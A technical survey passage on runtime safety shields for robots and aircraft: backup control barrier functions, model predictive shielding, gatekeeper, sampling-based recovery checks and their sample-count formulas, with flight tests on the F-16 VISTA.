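Much of the work on backup control barrier functions uses the same controller to reach the invariant set and to stay in it. This is restrictive because a controller that provably holds the system within its actuator limits often has to be gentle, and may therefore recover slowly. In *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a separate controller for each task, much as Bastani and colleagues did with their recovery policy. For a simple object with limited acceleration, multiplying the recovery controller's gains by 30 made the set of recoverable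 states much larger.

Van Wijk and colleagues then simulated a drone that had to land in a narrow space between two walls. With the standard method, the drone stayed close to its backup set and never reached the goal. With a separate recovery controller, it got much closer to the goal, and it landed when the method also adjusted that controller's gains during the flight. The drone was safe in all three cases. They point out that a badly chosen recovery controller can at worst leave the system with only its original backup set.

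Another approach is to enlarge the invariant set before deployment. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set that the designer has already verified. Its program searches for a larger set and a controller that safely steers the system from any state in it into the small one within a fixed time. The program proves the necessary inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares, which can never be negative. Under some additional conditions, the larger set is invariant if the new controller acts outside the small set and the old one acts inside it. The method needs equations of motion that are polynomial or well approximated by polynomials, and the search may miss the largest possible set.

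Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, enlarge the backup set while the machine is running. When a simulated recovery succeeds, their program can store a chain of balls of states along its path. The backup carries every state in one ball into the next, and the last ball lies inside the original backup set or a ball from an earlier chain. A later simulation can stop when it reaches any stored ball, because the rest of the route to safety is already proven. The full recovery can therefore take longer than the simulated period. The balls generally have to grow along the chain, except where the backup draws nearby paths together, so a long chain may have to start with very small ones. In simulation, a quadrotor completed its task while predicting less far ahead than the standard method did.

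All four 2026 methods assume the motion has no randomness, whereas the ball condition includes the disturbance through Δ(r). The designer of a machine that must cope with wind can use ideas from the four methods, but would have to prove again, with the disturbance included, that the enlarged sets are safe.

### Two backups on the F-16

The automatic ground collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 pilot over Arizona entered service in 2014. Its single fixed manoeuvre ends with a 5 g pull-up. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it needs little computing power on board, though an optimiser could find a better escape route for each situation. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots also trusted the fixed manoeuvre more because it resembled their own training. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres, and some designs for small drones have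 three or more. Systems with several manoeuvres commonly wait until only one would still work, then use it.

The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study of how late the system could wait, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided not to count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

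The system also has to detect when its manoeuvre might be harmful. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, nor does it activate if the aircraft is too slow, the nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a supporting subsystem has failed. With faulty navigation data, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report tests of a different design on the VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out flight software. Their backup is a level 180-degree turn, to the left or right depending on which is shorter. It serves for both altitude limits and a geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. A program continually simulates the turn and computes h, the smallest safety margin along the way and at the end. The aircraft then receives a mixture of commands:

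(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h)).

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable states, where the backup has full control. The positive number β determines how late the handover happens. Singletary and colleagues prove that, in their model, the aircraft never leaves the recoverable states.

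In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in fourteen tests over five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot kept some control throughout. In another, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the geofence and held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the boundary. The hardest tests combined a geofence, altitude limits and a g-force limit, and one lasted ten minutes.

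Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen tests as successes. The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the geofence, but it did exceed the g-force limits by fractions of a g. The filter restricted the commanded g-force to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the real aircraft overshot because its response is more complicated than the modeled one. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the pilot's and filter's commands opposed each other. Near the altitude floor, the filter began intervening earlier than necessary.

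The model treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. Ignoring airspeed changes matters because hard turns slow the aircraft, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. In one of the combined tests it banked at 75 degrees, and a level turn at that angle requires about 3.9 g, close to the 4 g limit. The results show that the design can work on a real fighter aircraft against a hostile pilot, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even fourteen independent random trials without a failure would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost one in five.

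### When the backup is not good enough

Some machines can't rest safely. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so f(x̄, ū, 0) = x̄ has no solution. The designer can use a repeating motion instead. Hobbs and colleagues mention holding circles for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. A spacecraft near a satellite can coast around it on an ellipse without using fuel. An aircraft uses fuel as it circles, so its holding circle is safe only until the tank runs low.

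This problem is easy to miss when the backup ends in a state that only looks safe. In the VISTA tests, the turn ended with the aircraft flying level and away from the geofence. That end state is sensible for a single straight boundary, but in a closed area the aircraft would eventually reach the opposite side, long after the simulated manoeuvre had ended.

If the disturbances are too large for any invariant ball, no radius satisfies the inequality, so the designer finds out during the calculation. Bastani and colleagues' method then leaves the invariant set empty. No simulated recovery can end in an empty set, so the shield rejects every action of the learned policy and always runs the recovery policy, without any proof of safety. The designer can look for a better stabilising controller, a different rest point or a tighter bound on the error, but none of these helps if the disturbance is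 unbounded.

Researchers can instead estimate the invariant set from simulations. Bastani and colleagues did this for two simulated walking robots, because they did not have the equations of motion in a form they could analyse. The shield may still work well, but its guarantee depends on a set that nobody has proved invariant.

A backup can also be so cautious that the machine stops making progress. The typical signs are a perfect safety record, very little reward, and a backup that is in control most of the time. Bastani and colleagues measured this on the harder version of the cart task by varying the number of steps the backup had to reach an invariant ball. The cart did far better with 25 steps than with none, and its results with 75 and 100 steps were similar.

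A bad learned policy can produce the same symptoms. In the longer cart runs, the shield always ended up using only the balancing controller, because the learned policy had never trained far along the track and behaved dangerously there. A better backup would not have made those actions safe. To find out which controller is causing the problem, the designer can test whether a stronger backup could have recovered from the actions the shield blocked.

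## Checking before each action that the backup can still take over

Once a designer has a backup controller and a set that it keeps invariant, the shield can test during the run whether a state is recoverable by simulating the backup from there. In Bastani's 2019 version of model predictive shielding, which assumes an exact model and no randomness, the shield does the following before every action:

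1. It computes the state x′ that would follow the learned policy's action.
2. If x′ is in the invariant set, it approves the action. If x′ is outside the safe set, it rejects the action.
3. Otherwise, it replaces x′ with the state one backup step later and returns to step 2.
4. If it has examined N states without a decision, it rejects the action.

After a rejection, the backup acts for one step, and then the shield tests the learned policy's next proposal.

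A run that starts in a recoverable state stays in recoverable states, by the same induction as before. If the shield approves an action, it has just checked that the action leads to a recoverable state. If the backup acts instead, let k be the number of steps it needs to reach the invariant set from the current state. If k is at least 1, the backup needs k − 1 more steps after this one. If k is 0, the system is already in the set, and the backup keeps it there.

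In the printed proof, Bastani calls the backup's half of this argument clear and skips the details. The case k = 0 requires that the backup never leave the set, but Bastani assumes only that the backup is safe from every state in it. The sets Bastani later constructs meet the stronger condition, but anyone who uses a different set should check that it does too.

The shield can also reject any action whose test takes too long, because the backup is already known to work from the current state. A slow computer therefore reduces the machine's productivity without making it less safe.

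### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² and the shield makes a decision once a second. The backup brakes until the car stops, and the invariant set contains every state in which the car is at rest in front of the obstacle. From speed v, the car needs v²/10 metres to stop.

At 20 m/s, the car covers 20 metres in the next second and then needs 40 metres to stop. It may therefore keep its speed only if the obstacle is at least 60 metres away. Suppose the obstacle is 66 metres away and the learned policy always proposes to keep the current speed:

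| Distance to obstacle | Speed | Distance left after one more second | Distance needed to stop | Shield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 m | 20 m/s | 46 m | 40 m | Continue |
| 46 m | 20 m/s | 26 m | 40 m | Brake |
| 28.5 m | 15 m/s | 13.5 m | 22.5 m | Brake |
| 16 m | 10 m/s | 6 m | 10 m | Brake |
| 8.5 m | 5 m/s | 3.5 m | 2.5 m | Continue |
| 3.5 m | 5 m/s | Collision | – | Brake |

The car stops 1 metre before the obstacle. With ten decisions a second instead of one, it could keep its speed of 20 m/s until the obstacle was 42 metres away, because it would travel only 2 metres between decisions.

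N limits the car's speed even on an empty road. Braking from 20 m/s takes four steps, so the shield must examine five states, counting the first, to reach one where the car is at rest. With N = 4, it would reject every action that leaves the car at 20 m/s, and a car that started from rest could never go faster than 15 m/s.

### What the simulation saves and what it costs

As with solving a safety game, the work of computing the recoverable states beforehand can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If the machine must operate in unfamiliar surroundings, the positions of the obstacles become state variables too. Model predictive shielding checks only the next state, using the obstacle positions detected by the sensors. This requires simulating up to N states before every action.

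*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compares the computing time of simulating the backup with that of a standard method, which approximates the largest possible invariant set. On a car that had to stay in its lane, modeled with three state variables, the standard method took 37.3 seconds in advance and then 0.5 milliseconds per decision. Simulating the backup took 1.4 milliseconds per decision and needed no advance computation. The simulation took 4.9 milliseconds per decision for a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, while the standard method can't handle more than four or five.

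However, simulation finds only the states from which one particular backup succeeds. In the lane example, a backup that held a set speed and steered gently gave a noticeably smaller set of states than the standard method. When Chen and colleagues made the backup slow to a stop and steer more aggressively, the two sets were almost identical.

A shield can also reduce performance without making a run safer. In Bastani's 2019 cart-pole tests with N = 100, the learned policy was perfectly safe without a shield over runs as long as those in training, and it travelled farther than the shielded policy. It needed the shield only when the runs were five times as long.

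### Switching later, or adjusting the action

Gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions use the same simulated backup in other ways. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares both with model predictive shielding.

Gatekeeper (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) simulates plans that follow the learned policy for some time and then switch to the backup. A plan is valid if it stays in the safe set and ends in the invariant set. Model predictive shielding tests only one such plan, which switches after a single step. Gatekeeper tests many switching times up to a limit and uses the latest one that gives a valid plan.

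This makes model predictive shielding a special case of gatekeeper. If the plan that switches after one step is valid, gatekeeper's search includes it, so gatekeeper also lets the learned policy act. But gatekeeper can also let the policy act when model predictive shielding would not. Suppose the car from the example is travelling at 20 m/s towards a railway crossing that lies between 44 and 70 metres ahead. The car may drive over the crossing but must not stop on it. Braking after one more second would stop the car at 60 metres, on the crossing, while braking after two would stop it at 80 metres, past the crossing. Gatekeeper finds the second plan and lets the car continue. Model predictive shielding tests only the first, so it brakes, and it keeps rejecting the learned policy's proposals until the car stands still 4 metres before the crossing. The car then can't get across, because from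 a low speed one step never takes it far enough to stop on the other side.

One second into gatekeeper's plan, immediate braking would stop the car on the tracks, so the backup alone can no longer keep it safe. The car must carry out the rest of the plan, including another second at 20 m/s. Gatekeeper therefore stores its last valid plan and follows it until it finds a new one. Under model predictive shielding, by contrast, the backup can take over at any step.

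Backup control barrier functions adjust the action instead of choosing between two controllers. As in the VISTA tests, the filter simulates the backup and computes the smallest safety margin h. It then picks the action closest to the learned policy's that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The rule can take more general forms, and Chen and colleagues enforce it separately at a series of points along the simulated path.) The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. An action that satisfies the rule always exists, because following the backup leaves the predicted path unchanged.

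For the car, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. At 66 metres and 20 m/s, h is 26 metres, and at constant speed it would shrink by 20 metres per second. With α = 0.5 per second, the rule lets h shrink by at most 13 metres per second, so the car brakes gently, at 1.75 m/s². It brakes at the full 5 m/s² only if h falls to zero. This filter would start to slow the car 80 metres from the obstacle, whereas model predictive shielding lets it hold its speed until it is 60 metres away. With a larger α, the filter would start braking later.

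The smoother control takes more computation. The filter must compute how a small change in the present state would alter the whole simulated path, and then solve an optimisation problem. On the 16-variable quadrotor, the optimisation took 28 milliseconds, in addition to 4.9 milliseconds for the simulation.

### Safe actions that the backup's path rules out

All three methods can override a policy that would have been safe, because they check whether the backup could succeed after each action. Suppose a driver on a clear road has an emergency plan to move into an empty lane on the far side of another car. When that car draws level, it blocks the emergency move, although driving straight on is as safe as before. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

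They tested it in two simulations, in which conventional controllers took the place of a learned policy. In the first, a robot had to travel along a hallway to a goal while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup drove the robot into a side pocket. In the second, a car followed a clear lane on a five-lane road, and its backup changed to an empty lane beyond an occupied one. The results are averages over five trials:

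| Task | Method | Steps with the main controller's action unchanged | Reached the goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 10.3 ms |
| Hallway | Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 1.3 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.9 ms |
| Road | Backup control barrier function | 60.8% | Yes | 27.9 ms |
| Road | Model predictive shielding | 67.5% | Yes | 2.6 ms |
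| Road | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.6 ms |

In the hallway, the robots using the first two methods kept retreating to the pocket. With Gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, and the method then found a plan that reached the goal, where the robot could also stay safely. Gatekeeper searched switching times up to ten seconds ahead. When Kim and colleagues simulated the candidate plans in parallel, the computing time fell to 1.3 milliseconds, about the same as for model predictive shielding.

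These scenarios suit gatekeeper, which one of the researchers, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop, and each task had only five trials. But the logical relation between gatekeeper and model predictive shielding doesn't depend on these experiments. Kim and colleagues also prove that gatekeeper leaves the action unchanged wherever a backup control barrier function does, except possibly at the edge of that region.

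Gatekeeper reduces the over-caution but does not remove it, because every plan must still end with a successful backup. If the search covers too short a time or too few switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) adds the learned policy to the candidate backups. If the policy's simulated path satisfies the constraints and the filter selects it, the filter doesn't intervene. However, this method guarantees safety only over a finite horizon. A path that is safe for ten seconds may end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable, so the other methods require the path to end in an invariant set.

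Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, derive a limit on how much performance a gatekeeper plan gives up, and the machine can compute this limit as it runs. They measure performance by how far the plan deviates from the desired path. This deviation is never negative and stays at zero until the plan switches to the backup, so the deviation after the switch is the most that a perfect planner could eliminate.

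They tested this version in a simulation of three aircraft flying in formation among 24 zones where weapons could reach them. The backup steered each follower onto the leader's path, which a planner had already found to be safe. Gatekeeper took 3.61 seconds to compute the whole flight, against 302.65 seconds for a general trajectory optimiser, and deviated from the formation by a similar amount. It was the only method that kept every aircraft out of the zones. The simulation did not account for collisions between the aircraft, which is a serious omission because the backup sends all of them onto the same path.

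### Using a backup that nobody has verified

The methods so far need a controller proved safe in at least a small set of states. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) constructs such controllers for vehicles and describes finding a valid pair of controller and set as the main difficulty of the approach. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by checking each of the backup's plans instead of the backup itself.

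At every step, the main controller proposes an action, and the backup proposes a list of commands that begins with this action. The shield simulates the list. If following the list and then repeating its last command would keep the system safe forever, the shield stores it in place of the old one. Otherwise, it keeps the old list. The machine then carries out the first command on the stored list and removes that command from the list.

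If a list of commands is safe forever, the rest of the list is still safe after the machine carries out the first command. A run that starts with a safe list therefore always has one for the next step, even if both controllers fail completely from then on. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the main controller stays in charge throughout if it proposes only recoverable actions, the backup finds a safe list whenever one exists, and the shield accepts every safe list.

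The designer still has to prove that the final state of a list is permanently safe, but a simple geometric argument can be enough. In the first test by Mehmood and colleagues, robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The shield accepted a list only if the robots never came too close to each other and ended up travelling at constant speed along lines that would not meet. Both controllers were optimisers that the researchers could make unreliable by stopping the computation early. In a run with twelve robots, the shield rejected the proposed list ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the limit of 1.7.

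The second test used simulated F-16s that flew towards each other from points around a circle. The backup consisted of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew without the shield, two passed within 175 feet of each other. With the shield set to keep them at least 1,500 feet apart, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. The shield also kept fifteen aircraft, with 240 state variables in total, at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Four aircraft crossed safely with or without the shield, but with it they stayed much closer to their direct routes, and the smallest distance was 1,600 feet instead of 5,342.

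A laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the system made a decision every two seconds. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions, so a real system would probably have to simulate them in parallel. A stored list also can't respond to anything unexpected, whereas a backup controller reacts to the state it observes. If positions or motion are uncertain, the range of possible states can grow as the list runs. The shield then has to check that whole range, which took about two milliseconds for seven robots.

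### Recovering without abandoning the task

A backup that only stops the machine can prevent it from finishing its task. The simulated bicycle, for example, stayed safe but got no further in about half its runs. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) lets a planner choose the recovery, so that a robot can go around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it.

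The shield tests the learned policy's action as before. If the action fails, the planner searches for the n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, that maximise

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where R is the reward for an action in a given state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Q is the learning agent's estimate of all the reward still to come, so it covers what happens after the plan ends. The planner may use only states from which the ordinary backup could still rescue the robot. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, and the shield starts again at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup acts, so the safety proof still holds.

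Banerjee and colleagues call the average reward lost through the shield's replacement actions the "recovery regret". They prove that, if the planner has unlimited time to search, this regret shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ as the plan length n grows. The bound is weak for short plans. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a five-step plan reduces it by only 5%.

Their experiments did use five-step plans, and the results were much better than the theorem alone would suggest. They trained agents on thirteen tasks. On the eight with moving obstacles, the shield intervened an average of 21.3 times per episode with the planner and 90.4 times with ordinary model predictive shielding. (These averages come from the results for each task. The paper also quotes 24.7 and 124.1, which don't match.) The average total reward on those eight tasks was 11.9 with the planner and 7.3 without it.

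The planner reduced interventions most on a task where the robot had to pass through small openings in two thick, rotating walls around its goal. In the version where the robot could accelerate in any direction, interventions fell from 239.8 to 24.2 per episode, and the reward rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The ordinary backup pushed the robot back out of the first opening, so by the end of training most agents using it never got past that opening. The planner took the robot through, and the learned policy could train on the actions that worked. The planner made little difference on several easier tasks.

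Planning took about 0.4 seconds at each step where the shield intervened, using unoptimised code on a single processor core. That is too slow for a robot that makes ten decisions a second, although the ordinary backup could act whenever the planner didn't finish in time. The search time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

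## Testing the backup by random simulation

Simulating the backup once is enough only if the model predicts the motion exactly. In wind, a gust may make the actual recovery fail even though the simulated one succeeded. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, added random disturbances to simulations of a cart-pole and two moving particles. A shield that ignored the disturbances in its simulations was only slightly safer than no shield.

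Statistical model predictive shielding, a 2021 method by Bastani and colleagues, simulates many recovery attempts, each with different random disturbances. It approves an action only if all of them succeed.

### One check, step by step

Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It draws a random sequence of disturbances from the distribution that the model assumes.
2. It simulates the learned policy's action and the backup's recovery, as in the version without randomness, but with these disturbances.
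3. If the recovery fails, it rejects the action and the backup acts.
4. Otherwise it starts again with a new sequence. After K successes in a row, it approves the action.

An approval always takes K simulations, but a rejection can take far fewer. If half of all recoveries would fail, the first failure comes after two simulations on average.

The disturbance sequences must be independent of each other, but the disturbances within a sequence may be dependent, as when a gust lasts several steps.

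### How many simulations are enough

Let p be the true probability that the system fails to recover after the proposed action. Nobody knows p, but each simulation succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all K succeed with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. If p is at least ε, this is at most (1 − ε)ᴷ. To keep the probability of a wrong approval at or below δ, the designer needs (1 − ε)ᴷ ≤ δ. Solving for K and rounding up gives

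**K = ⌈ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε)⌉.**

For ε = δ = 0.05, the fraction is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so K is 59. For ε = δ = 0.01, it is 4.605/0.01005 = 458.2, so K is 459. K doesn't depend on the number of state variables, because each simulation yields only a yes or a no, though each simulation may take longer for a larger machine.

When ε is small, K is close to ln(1/δ)/ε, so K grows much faster as ε shrinks than as δ shrinks. Starting from 59 simulations, reducing δ to one in a million raises K to 270. Reducing ε to one in a million instead raises it to about three million.

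The 2021 paper has a misprint in its experimental settings. It gives ε = δ = 0.95 and K = 59, but the formula gives K = 1 for those values, so 0.95 is presumably the value of 1 − ε and 1 − δ.

The formula is much older than shielding. Nuclear engineers call it the Wilks method, after a 1941 paper. Pérot, Le Cocguen and colleagues used it in *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019) to decide how many of 2,714 waste drums to test for hydrogen, since measuring one drum took more than a month. Their table lists 59 measurements for a limit that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence, and 459 for one that covers 99% of cases with 99% confidence.

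### Why the test refuses many safe actions

Bastani and colleagues write that the test's result is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. Their calculation supports this only for actions that are too risky. It puts no limit on how often the shield refuses an action that is safe enough. The probability of approval, (1 − p)ᴷ, depends on the action's true risk:

| True risk of the action | Approved with K = 22 | Approved with K = 59 | Approved with K = 459 |
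|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% | 0.2% | Almost never |
| 5% | 32% | 4.8% | Almost never |
| 1% | 80% | 55% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 96% |

With K = 59, the shield is supposed to accept actions with a risk below 5%, but it rejects an action with a 1% risk almost half the time. An action's risk has to be far below ε for it to pass reliably.

A wrong refusal only slows progress, because the backup continues a recovery whose risk the shield accepted when it last approved an action. For this reason, the paper's proof probably doesn't need the assumption it makes at one point, that the test agrees with a perfect test on both approvals and refusals.

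To reduce wrong refusals, a designer can let the shield approve an action if at most k of K simulations fail, with K large enough that an action of risk ε would pass with probability at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, allowing one failure (k = 1) raises K from 59 to 93, and an action with a risk of 1% then passes 76% of the time instead of 55%. Pérot and colleagues similarly used 38 drums where 22 would have been enough, which let them take the second-highest reading as their limit instead of the highest.

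The shield must not repeat a failed test with new random numbers until it passes. An action with a 5% risk has a 4.8% chance of passing one test, but a 63% chance of passing at least one of twenty. The same problem arises if the shield tests twenty different actions, each with a 5% risk, and takes any that passes. To keep δ valid for the whole search, the designer can run each test with δ divided by the number of tests.

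### Why estimating a whole region takes more samples

Robust model predictive shielding, Li and Bastani's 2019 method, also uses random simulations but is designed to get more information from them. Its backup controller plans a path to a rest point, then corrects its course at every step to stay near that path. The shield simulates this recovery many times and, for each step, fits a box around all the simulated deviations from the plan. It approves the action if the boxes, placed along the planned path, all lie inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set.

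Each box should contain the true deviation with probability at least 1 − ε. Li and Bastani use a general theorem from statistical learning, which requires a number of samples M such that

M ≥ (n·ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of state variables and e is about 2.718. M appears on both sides, so the designer has to solve for it numerically. The important difference is the ε² in the denominator. Making ε ten times smaller takes more than a hundred times as many samples, whereas the 2021 test needs only about ten times as many if δ stays the same.

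Bastani and colleagues estimated how long each method takes per decision on the cart-pole. The sample counts below follow from the two formulas with n = 4:

| ε = δ | Simulations, 2021 method | Time per decision | Simulations, 2019 method | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | About 3,800 | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | About 17,900 | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | About 605,000 | 1,958.37 s |

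In both methods, the computation time grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of simulations. Each simulation seems to take longer in the 2021 method, about 7 milliseconds against 3, so the method is faster only because it needs fewer of them. At 0.39 seconds per decision, the controller could still act only two or three times a second, which is slow for a cart that has to balance a pole, although running the simulations in parallel could shorten the time.

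The comparison favors the older method because that method's ε applies to each box separately. A recovery of T steps has T + 1 boxes, and the bounds on both kinds of error grow by that factor. The 2021 test counts a whole simulated recovery as one success or failure, so its ε covers every step. The older formula also seems to give too few samples. It uses n as the VC dimension of a box, a measure of how flexibly a shape can fit data, but the standard value is 2n. Correcting this would nearly double M.

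Boxes can also be too conservative. Suppose half the simulated recoveries pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A box around all of them contains the obstacle, so the shield rejects the action even though every simulated path was safe.

A region can also be estimated with a number of samples that grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε². *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) uses a bound from scenario optimisation, which fits the smallest suitable set around the samples. The bound requires (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) samples, where m is the number of quantities to fit. A box in four dimensions has eight limits, so m = 8, and ε = δ = 0.05 gives 440 samples, compared with 17,900 under the 1/ε² bound.

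Another way is to fit the region with some samples and test it with fresh ones, which requires the same kind of calculation as the 2021 shield. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, estimated where a simulated quadrotor could be after five seconds, using 3,000 samples and a δ of one in a billion. Fitting the region with 1,000 samples and testing it with the other 2,000 took less than a minute and gave an upper limit of 1.9% on the probability of the quadrotor ending up outside it. A method that used all 3,000 for fitting, with no separate test, took about five and a half hours and gave a limit of 5.1%.

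Conformal prediction is a popular method that enlarges a region until it covers enough of a calibration sample. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) proved that conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee than the fresh-sample test when both must accept however many failures occur. A shield only needs a decision about one action, so the 2021 method uses the test without computing a region.

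Li and Bastani found their method too slow to run as designed. They computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee. They also used only 1,500 samples. By their formula, with δ = 0.05, each box could miss up to 15% of the possible deviations, so for seven or more boxes the combined limit is above 100% and provides no guarantee.

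Their shield still worked well. They ran 50 scenarios with each of three random seeds on the cart-pole and the two particles, and no run with the robust shield was unsafe. Without a shield, the learned policy was often unsafe. On the hardest task, where the particle steered like a car between random obstacles, the shield reduced the probability of reaching the goal by about 20%.

### When the accepted risk has to be tiny

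Even when the number of simulations grows only as 1/ε, strict risk limits require too many. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) targets a per-step risk of one in 100,000. With δ = 0.01, the formula requires about 460,000 simulations before every action. (The paper says 46,000, which is the number for one in 10,000.) The paper's model is a Gaussian process, which learns the motion from data and estimates its own uncertainty. Simulating it is slow. On the cart-pole, checking 5,000 recoveries of 100 steps took 116 seconds.

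Goodall replaced the simulations with a calculation. It approximates the possible states at each step of the recovery with a normal distribution and checks whether an ellipsoid around the mean lies inside the safe set. A smaller ε makes the ellipsoid larger but doesn't change the computing time. Checking the same 100-step recovery took 6.5 seconds, which is still far too slow for a real cart.

This calculation depends on the normal approximation being accurate for very rare events. Goodall tested the approximation with 5,000 samples at each step. The distributions mostly passed on the cart-pole, but on the tasks with obstacles they were measurably skewed at nearly all the later steps. Even a pass is weak evidence that the approximation is accurate for risks as small as one in 100,000, because 5,000 samples will usually contain no event that rare.

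If the system has a finite, manageable number of states, the shield can avoid sampling in another way. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the backup by reinforcement learning and compute its probability of failure from a known or estimated model. A third version of their method learns the probability directly from experience, without a model. When either the model or the probability is learned, the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimate has become.

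### Cart-poles and bicycles

In the main experiments of Bastani and colleagues, each simulated recovery could last 100 steps and the shield used K = 59. They ran each task 100 times, first as the learned policy had practised it and then in an altered version:

| Task | Learned policy alone | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | Mostly safe | Always safe. The balancing controller first righted the pole, and then the learned and recovery policies took turns. |
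| Cart-pole, 1,000 steps, with noise added to the state | Very poor | Always safe. In the end, only the balancing controller acted. |
| Bicycle with two small obstacles | An accident in every run | Always safe. In about half the runs, the bicycle stopped for good. In the others, the learned policy acted most of the time. |
| Bicycle with obstacles of four times the radius, and noise added to the actions | Very poor | Always safe. The controller that holds the bicycle still acted almost all the time. |

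The shield sometimes reduced the reward, which was the distance travelled. When a run became unsafe, the researchers still counted the distance up to that point, so an unsafe policy could score well. On the altered cart-pole, the learned policy travelled farther than the shielded one by behaving unsafely.

The altered bicycle task was also much harder than one would expect from the change in radius, because the two enlarged obstacles always overlap and the bicycle would have had to steer around both at once.

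A hundred safe runs rule out only failure rates above about 3% per run, at 95% confidence, according to the formula for K. That is still much better than the shield's guarantee, which allows a 5% risk at every approved action. One likely reason is that the test mostly approves actions far safer than ε requires. Another is that the backup was in control much of the time, especially in the altered tasks, so those results are largely evidence about the balancing controllers.

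The altered tasks also broke the theory's assumption of bounded disturbances, because the added noise followed a normal distribution.

In another task, the bicycle rode through a hallway and sensed its surroundings only with a laser range finder. The shield allowed an action only if the bicycle could still stop within the area visible to the range finder. The results followed the same pattern, including when the researchers raised the bicycle's top speed.

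### Walking robots with an estimated invariant set

Bastani and colleagues also tested two walking robots in the simulator MuJoCo. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, had to keep its head above a certain height, and the four-legged ant had to avoid an obstacle. They also tested the ant with the obstacle moved after training. The half-cheetah's learned policy was sometimes unsafe even under its training conditions, so they did not make that task harder.

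In the 2019 work, the researchers used a shortcut to estimate the invariant sets for these robots. They simulated the balancing controller for a long time and fitted a region around the states it visited. The formula for K still limits the risk that the backup fails to reach this region, but a simulation counted as a success may end in a state from which the robot later falls.

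## How small risks add up over a run

The sampling test limits the risk of one approved action, but a cart takes hundreds of actions in a run. A designer can get a limit for the whole run by tracing every failure back to the last approval before it.

### From one approval to a whole run

Suppose for now that the test makes no mistakes, so every approved action has a risk of at most ε. That risk covers the action and the recovery that would follow if the backup took over at the next step. Suppose also that the model is exact and the run starts in the backup's invariant set.

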